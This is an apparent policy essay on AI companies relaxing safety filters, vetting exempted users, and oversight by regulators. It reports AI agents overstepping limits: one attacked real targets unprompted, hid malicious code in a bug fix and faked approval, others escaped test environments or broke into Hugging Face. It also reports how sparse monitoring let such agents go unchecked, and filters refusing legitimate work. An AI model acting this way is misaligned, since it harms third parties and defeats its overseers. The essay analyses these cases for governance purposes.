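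Since October 2024, Anthropic had planned to judge prospective partners on their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of their proposed work. This vetting would serve as a "compensating control" where the work required weaker safeguards. The plan is still on the company's policy page (Anthropic 2026). By February 2026, the company was manually vetting the users it exempted from its classifiers.

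OpenAI has a similar scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. In April OpenAI gave the most thoroughly vetted users access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that it had trained to refuse less security work.

When Anthropic exempts a user from a filter, the model's weights stay the same, so earlier tests of its abilities and conduct remain valid. OpenAI instead trains a more permissive version, which is a new model, so tests of the ordinary version no longer fully apply. However, the permissive model is less likely to refuse legitimate work, whereas removing a filter doesn't change the refusals a model learned in training.

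#### How much vetting can do

Vetting can greatly reduce the risk, because very few people want to cause mass harm. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 does, and vetting rejects nine in ten of those. A scheme with 5,000 approved users would then have about a 5% chance of including one such person. Without effective vetting, a group the size of Anthropic's contractor workforce would include about five. The real proportions are unknown, and people who want to cause mass harm may be especially likely to apply for access to an unfiltered model.

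Evidence about a user also becomes worthless when someone else gains that user's access. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. Thezvi thinks the contractors are unlikely to have worked on weapons, and would worry more that they copied the model's abilities by collecting its answers.

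Stolen access is a reason to keep records. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards storing conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. The company says it has seen attackers use compromised accounts against the accounts' owners, and that it caught several of them only by looking across many requests. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want nothing stored, but without records the company can't recheck whether an exempted user is trustworthy.

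An attacker might also take over an exempted user's agent by hiding instructions in a web page. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. One of its arguments is that anyone who could reliably hijack such agents could profit by using them for ordinary work without paying, yet no large operation of this kind is known. This is fair evidence that hijacking agents on a large scale is hard, but weaker evidence about an attacker who needs only one agent for a few days.

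Finally, vetting customers protects less if an equally capable model is available to everyone. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3 is already such a model. If that is right, the restriction mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules. But the models have to be compared separately on each subject, since one that equals Mythos 5 at finding security holes may be much weaker on pathogens.

#### The people whose work was blocked

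Exemptions exist largely because filters stop legitimate work, such as the techtipsy engineer's security fix and the biology questions that Fable 5 diverted at launch. Thezvi, who takes the danger seriously, calls Fable 5's original biology classifiers draconian.

Anthropic has responded by letting some users apply for exemptions and by making the biology classifier more precise. The exemptions suit companies and research institutes, which can show who they are and what they are working on. A student with a question about vaccines is unlikely to apply and wait several days for an answer, so only a better filter helps people like that.

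The two responses also need different evidence. To exempt an institute, Anthropic has to know something about it, but to narrow the filter for everybody, it has to show that the newly allowed questions are harmless even when a stranger asks them, and that attackers cannot disguise dangerous questions as harmless ones. A fall in wrongly blocked questions shows only the benefit of narrowing the filter, so the company also has to measure how many dangerous questions get through.

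#### A trustworthy user and a model that attacked strangers

In late July 2026 AISI tested several models on a security challenge with their normal safeguards off and internet access deliberately provided. AISI is a government institute whose job is to test models, so nobody had reason to doubt the user. ai.rud.is reports that in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, a model took action against real targets on its own. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

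In the most serious case, the agent searched for its target by keyword and chose the wrong software project. It registered accounts through an anonymising network and submitted a real bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. Then it used a second account to fake approval of the change.

The vetting was a check on whether the user would misuse the model, but the danger came from what the model itself did. Before a company switches off a safeguard that protects against both risks, it needs evidence about both the user and the model. It can exempt a trusted tester from the classifiers that block dangerous requests while keeping the controls that stop an agent from reaching strangers' computers.

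The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July had a similar cause. Anthropic explains that the models had their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. The incidents were in effect accidental tests of safety training without filters, and the training did not prevent the attacks. In some cases an older model carried on after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the latest model stopped when it recognised this. That suggests improvement, but so few incidents can't establish a trend.

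Sparse monitoring made such behaviour harder to catch. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all happened in a category of traffic where its monitor checked only 0.2% of the traffic. If a monitor checks exchanges at random at that rate, an agent that makes 100 exchanges has an 82% chance of never being checked. Sampling may be enough to estimate how often models misbehave, but it rarely stops a particular agent.

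Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal work by agents that use its leading models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that Anthropic has asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices. The company is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These measures add the missing evidence about the conditions in which an exempted user will run the model, which an identity check cannot supply.

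### ChatGPT's restrictions on mental health

The restrictions that OpenAI relaxed applied to ordinary users. During 2025, families and journalists described cases in which ChatGPT had encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, and in August the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive. It retrained the model's responses, added parental controls and began to route some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons before it answers.

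On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and had new tools, so it could safely relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. He acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He also said that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it from December.

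OpenAI published its figures 13 days later. It estimated how many users showed signs of each problem in a given week, and used an automated grader to measure how often the model's answers in difficult test conversations met OpenAI's standards.

| Problem | Users showing signs in a week | Earlier GPT-5 met the standard | Updated GPT-5 met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
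| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

About 1.2 million people make up 0.15% of the roughly 800 million weekly users. The failure rates in the table do not apply to all of them, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test. It estimated that the update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in real traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the problem.

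This is a large improvement, but between a fifth and a third of the unsatisfactory answers remain. Clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 91% from an automated grader is less exact than it appears. When clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, a real but smaller gain than the automated scores suggest. None of these measurements shows whether users' health improved.

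A more basic problem with using the figures to justify relaxing the restrictions is that they describe the model before the relaxation. They show that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more careful, and the company proposed to use that result to justify making it less careful in other respects. This could work if the restrictions on healthy users did nothing to protect vulnerable ones. But a warmer, more personal chatbot might well increase emotional reliance, one of the three problems in the table, so OpenAI needed the same measurements for the looser version.

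Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, made a related criticism in the *New York Times*. He wanted the company to prove its claim, and pointed out that it had published the share of users with signs of trouble but no comparable figures for earlier months. Without those figures, nobody outside the company could tell whether the problem had shrunk. OpenAI did say it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, which would at least make later versions comparable.

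OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations depended on evidence about the user's age, since the company had to keep children out. OpenAI missed the December date. In January 2026 it began using a system that estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that the system had at one stage mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

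## The rules for AI companies that change their safeguards

OpenAI decided for itself that it was safe to relax ChatGPT's safeguards. No authority has to approve when an AI company loosens a filter on a released model, whereas an airline needs the FAA's approval before it can fly a twin-engine aircraft farther from an airport. The main constraint on an AI company is its own safety policy, though laws in Europe and the US add some duties to assess, publish and report.

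Most of these rules concern catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It would probably not cover a chatbot that harms many users' mental health one at a time.

Suppose a company has released a model with a classifier meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. The classifier scores each request and blocks any above 0.5. It blocks too many requests from students, so the company wants to raise the threshold to 0.7 without changing the model's weights.

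### What the companies have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from 8 July 2026 comes closest to forbidding the removal of a safeguard. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It may change the details, but says it will "maintain equally or more robust measures over time".

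These promises could set different minimums. An early version of the classifiers let through 4.4% of attacks in Anthropic's main automated test. If today's filter lets through 1%, loosening it to 3% would keep the first promise but seemingly break the second, unless another measure compensated. The policy doesn't specify a test for comparing filters, so Anthropic would have to use its own judgment.

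The public would learn of the change after it was made. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The reports come out every three to six months, and each need not cover the 30 days before publication, so a change made just after one report's cut-off date could go unpublished for about seven months.

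Anthropic's policy protects monitors on a model's own conduct less than it protects weapons filters. For misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, Anthropic promises only to describe its monitoring and the overall risk. It has stricter plans for models that can automate its research. Anthropic could halve the share of internal traffic it monitors without breaking any stated minimum. The policy also sets no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that it uses to meet legal requirements.

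Anthropic can change the policy too. Its board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one that let the Trust request outside reviews, but the policy is a weak guarantee because Anthropic can rewrite it at short notice.

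OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a new review when a significant change to a model's deployment means the existing safeguards report no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the model's weights and adding significant features. Switching off a filter that the report relied on seems to qualify too, but moving a filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 might not. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

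A safeguards report must describe the ways severe harm could happen, which safeguards address each one, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. Outsiders test the safeguards only if OpenAI considers it warranted and good testing is available.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of this framework on 18 August because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still using the framework to rate a new model.

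OpenAI described a newer procedure in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use them outside research, and another before public release. These reviews have already delayed at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But because both reviews happen before public release, loosening a filter afterward wouldn't trigger one unless OpenAI also reviews later changes.

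OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies safety cases to released models. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after a company governance body finds its safety case adequate. Google DeepMind then updates the case as it learns more, and may change the safeguards. Loosening a filter would plausibly require such an update, but Google employees would judge it.

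### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to lower its safeguards because of a competitor. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, and then meet three conditions:

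- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The marginal-risk argument behind the clause is partly persuasive, because OpenAI's filter would stop only people who don't switch to the rival's model. But the first condition fails if OpenAI's model is better at the dangerous subject or reaches many people who would never have found the rival's.

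The conditions also leave out how removing a safeguard can make it much harder to bring back, even if the removal adds little risk today. Once two companies have dropped their filters, neither can reduce the risk much by restoring only its own, because attackers will use the other company's model. Both would have to act together.

The third condition prevents companies that follow it from racing each other to cut safeguards, since two companies cannot each be more protective than the other. But all of them could still lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful developer.

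Anthropic has no equivalent clause for its weapons filters, but in February 2026 it dropped an older promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now publishes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve the Risk Report, but the board and the Trust must approve it if a decision to go ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to existing risk.

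Competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to do the same for its own most capable models, and to delay development until it can. Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework, stating that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

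### The law in Europe and the United States

#### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a straightforward way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter comes closest of these rules to requiring a new assessment before a company reduces a safeguard. A signatory writes a report for each of its most advanced models, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. If something materially undermines the explanation, the company must reassess the risk and update the report. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish both before making the changed model available.

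The company gives the report to the European Commission's AI Office, which does not have to approve it. Independent evaluators normally take part in a full assessment, though the code allows exceptions, for example when the company can't find qualified ones.

In the example, much depends on what counts as material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists possible reasons for an update, including further training that changes a model's capabilities, riskier uses and serious incidents. The list does not include weaker safeguards, though removing a filter would clearly undermine an explanation that relied on it. If the company only raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, it could argue that the explanation still holds. It could also argue that a classifier running beside the model is not part of the model, so the assessment need not come first.

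OpenAI also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. That is a poor test for safeguards, because loosening a filter raises the risk without changing the model's capabilities.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

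Raising the classifier's threshold does not modify the model, so it probably wouldn't require a new summary. It might require a new framework, depending on how precisely the company had described the classifier. A company that had promised to block 95% of a standard set of attacks would have to keep that promise or publicly change it. OpenAI's framework mentions classifiers, automated detection and human review but sets no performance figures for them, so OpenAI could loosen a classifier without contradicting it. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

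California can act after something has gone wrong. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards. Such an order could be as binding as a regulator's condition, but it would come after the incidents, and only if the state wins.

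New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, resembles California's SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 generally gives them 15 days. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but companies will not need that office's permission to loosen a filter.

#### The federal framework

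A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Early access to new models would not by itself reveal that a company had loosened a filter on an old one. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the framework's details were still secret in November, so outsiders cannot check whether companies have agreed to report such changes.

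The government has nevertheless shown that it can take a model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. Without published criteria, a company can't know which safeguards it has to keep to avoid a forced withdrawal.

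### Powers that aviation and medical regulators have

The FAA and the FDA have four powers that matter when a company wants to relax a safeguard, and AI regulators have only some of them.

| Power | FAA and FDA | European Commission | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a change in advance | Yes, for significant changes | No | No |
| Examine the evidence | Test data, records and inspections | Can demand documents and test the model | Mostly the company's own summaries |
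| Require incident reports | Yes, including some malfunctions that hurt nobody | Yes, for serious incidents | Yes, for critical safety incidents |
| Withdraw permission | Yes | Can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model | Not under these two laws |

The Commission's powers, which the AI Act scheduled to begin in August 2026, are closest to those of a traditional regulator. It can test a model itself instead of relying on the company's report. But it may not know to test a model after a company relaxes a safeguard, because the company may never mention a change it considers immaterial.

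The gap is clearest in incident reporting. A medical device maker must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred, even if nobody was hurt the first time. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm, except when a model deceives its developer. Anthropic found no clear misuse during the eleven months when contractors used its models without weapons filters, so that failure would probably not have counted as an incident. The public learned of it because Anthropic chose to publish Risk Reports.

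### Whether regulators should approve relaxations in advance

A company that judges whether its own evidence justifies removing a safeguard can save money by deciding that it does, while an outside regulator would gain nothing from the saving. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks every token, adds roughly 20% to computing costs. On work that would otherwise cost $1 billion, dropping the monitor would save around $200 million.

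During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A regulator reviewing the decision might have made the same mistake, but OpenAI would at least have had to explain its estimate to someone with no stake in it.

Internal reviewers also depend on the company for their jobs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, a company can reorganise its own reviewers whenever it likes, which it cannot do to a regulator.

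The other main argument for approval is that the applicant could not change the criteria. An airline can't change the FAA's limit on engine shutdowns in the week before it applies. Thezvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the AI company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because rules they could never relax would have to be lenient from the start. But he thinks the bar for changing them should be much higher than it is, especially when a company has a release waiting.

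Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, and it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. A fixed pass mark would also be useless once every model scored above it. That is a reason to update the tests regularly, but someone other than the applicant can do this.

An independent reviewer can also make the wrong decision. The FAA missed engine problems when it gave the Boeing 777 early approval, but the approval still worked because the agency kept collecting reports and could reverse its decision.

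#### Fast changes

AI companies update models and filters far more often than manufacturers redesign engines. If every change to a filter needed a month's review, a classifier retrained to stop a new jailbreak would be deployed weeks too late. A rule could avoid this delay by requiring approval only for changes that weaken a safeguard, and by letting a regulator approve a plan for routine changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical software.

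It is not always obvious whether a change to a safeguard is a reduction. A new classifier may stop more attacks of one kind and fewer of another, or work as well as the old one and cost much less to run. A regulator could require tests of both versions. If the old one lets through 4.4% of attacks and the new one 5.4%, a test needs about 7,300 attacks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Automated tests can easily supply that many, but skilled attackers work more slowly, so their part of the test would cause most of the delay.

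#### No agreed tests

The lack of reliable tests is a serious objection to requiring a regulator's approval, because the regulator might approve any request with enough paperwork, or refuse every request. But companies now make the same decisions with the same tests, and leaving the choice to the company that wants to remove a filter does not improve the evidence that the filter is unnecessary.

A regulator can also decide without a precise failure rate. The NRC lets a nuclear plant omit a backup only if the plant would be safe enough even when the software fails. A regulator could similarly assume that attackers can get past a language model's refusal training, and then ask how much the model could help them. A weak model would pass this test, but a model that outperforms experts in dangerous areas of biology would have to keep its filter until developers had much better evidence.

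#### The cost of delay

Suppose a popular model handles 100 million requests a day and its filter wrongly refuses one in 2,000, or 50,000 a day. A more precise filter would avoid 85% of those refusals. Waiting 30 days for approval would cause about 1.3 million unnecessary refusals. Most would be a minor nuisance, but some would delay a doctor or a vaccine researcher. A regulator could reduce the harm by allowing the new filter for verified researchers while it decides whether to allow it for everyone.

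Requiring approval to remove a filter could also discourage companies from adding one, because the rule would burden them but not less careful competitors that never had a filter. To avoid this, the regulator would have to assess whether any safeguards are missing when a model is first released. It would also have to cover open-weight models, whose developers cannot control what filters other people run.

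Prior approval makes most sense for filters against weapons that could kill large numbers of people, because a company can't undo a mistake there by switching the filter back on. It makes much less sense for a filter that annoys users and prevents only minor harm, where prompt public notice and good records would be far less burdensome and would let others catch a mistake.

### Outside review of safety cases

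Outside review would provide some independence without a new regulator. Anthropic's policy requires it when a Risk Report is too redacted for readers to judge its conclusions and covers models that the company believes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times.

The terms for these reviews are good. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they see almost everything. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days and may withhold only confidential information from those comments. METR had less freedom in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication of its review.

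The timing of the review is a weakness, because Anthropic sends reviewers the report after the chief executive has approved it, at about the same time as it goes to the board. The reviewers cannot block anything. If the company loosens a filter between reports, they may not examine the change for months. Under the policy, an outside party also does a check about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

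Both companies say they want stronger oversight. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate. Until governments set this up, Anthropic suggests using auditors or standards bodies. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules and supports four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment.

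Testing before deployment would not catch a filter that a company loosens six months later. Catching such a change would require the company to notify the reviewer before weakening any safeguard that its safety case relied on, and the reviewer to repeat the relevant attack tests with the new settings.

A reviewer could also check that the service stops when a safeguard is missing. OpenAI already does something similar in research, where its frontier models stop producing output if its Control Room, the system that can halt them, becomes unavailable. If Anthropic's contractor platforms had been designed not to run without a working classifier, the company could have discovered the missing filters on the first day.
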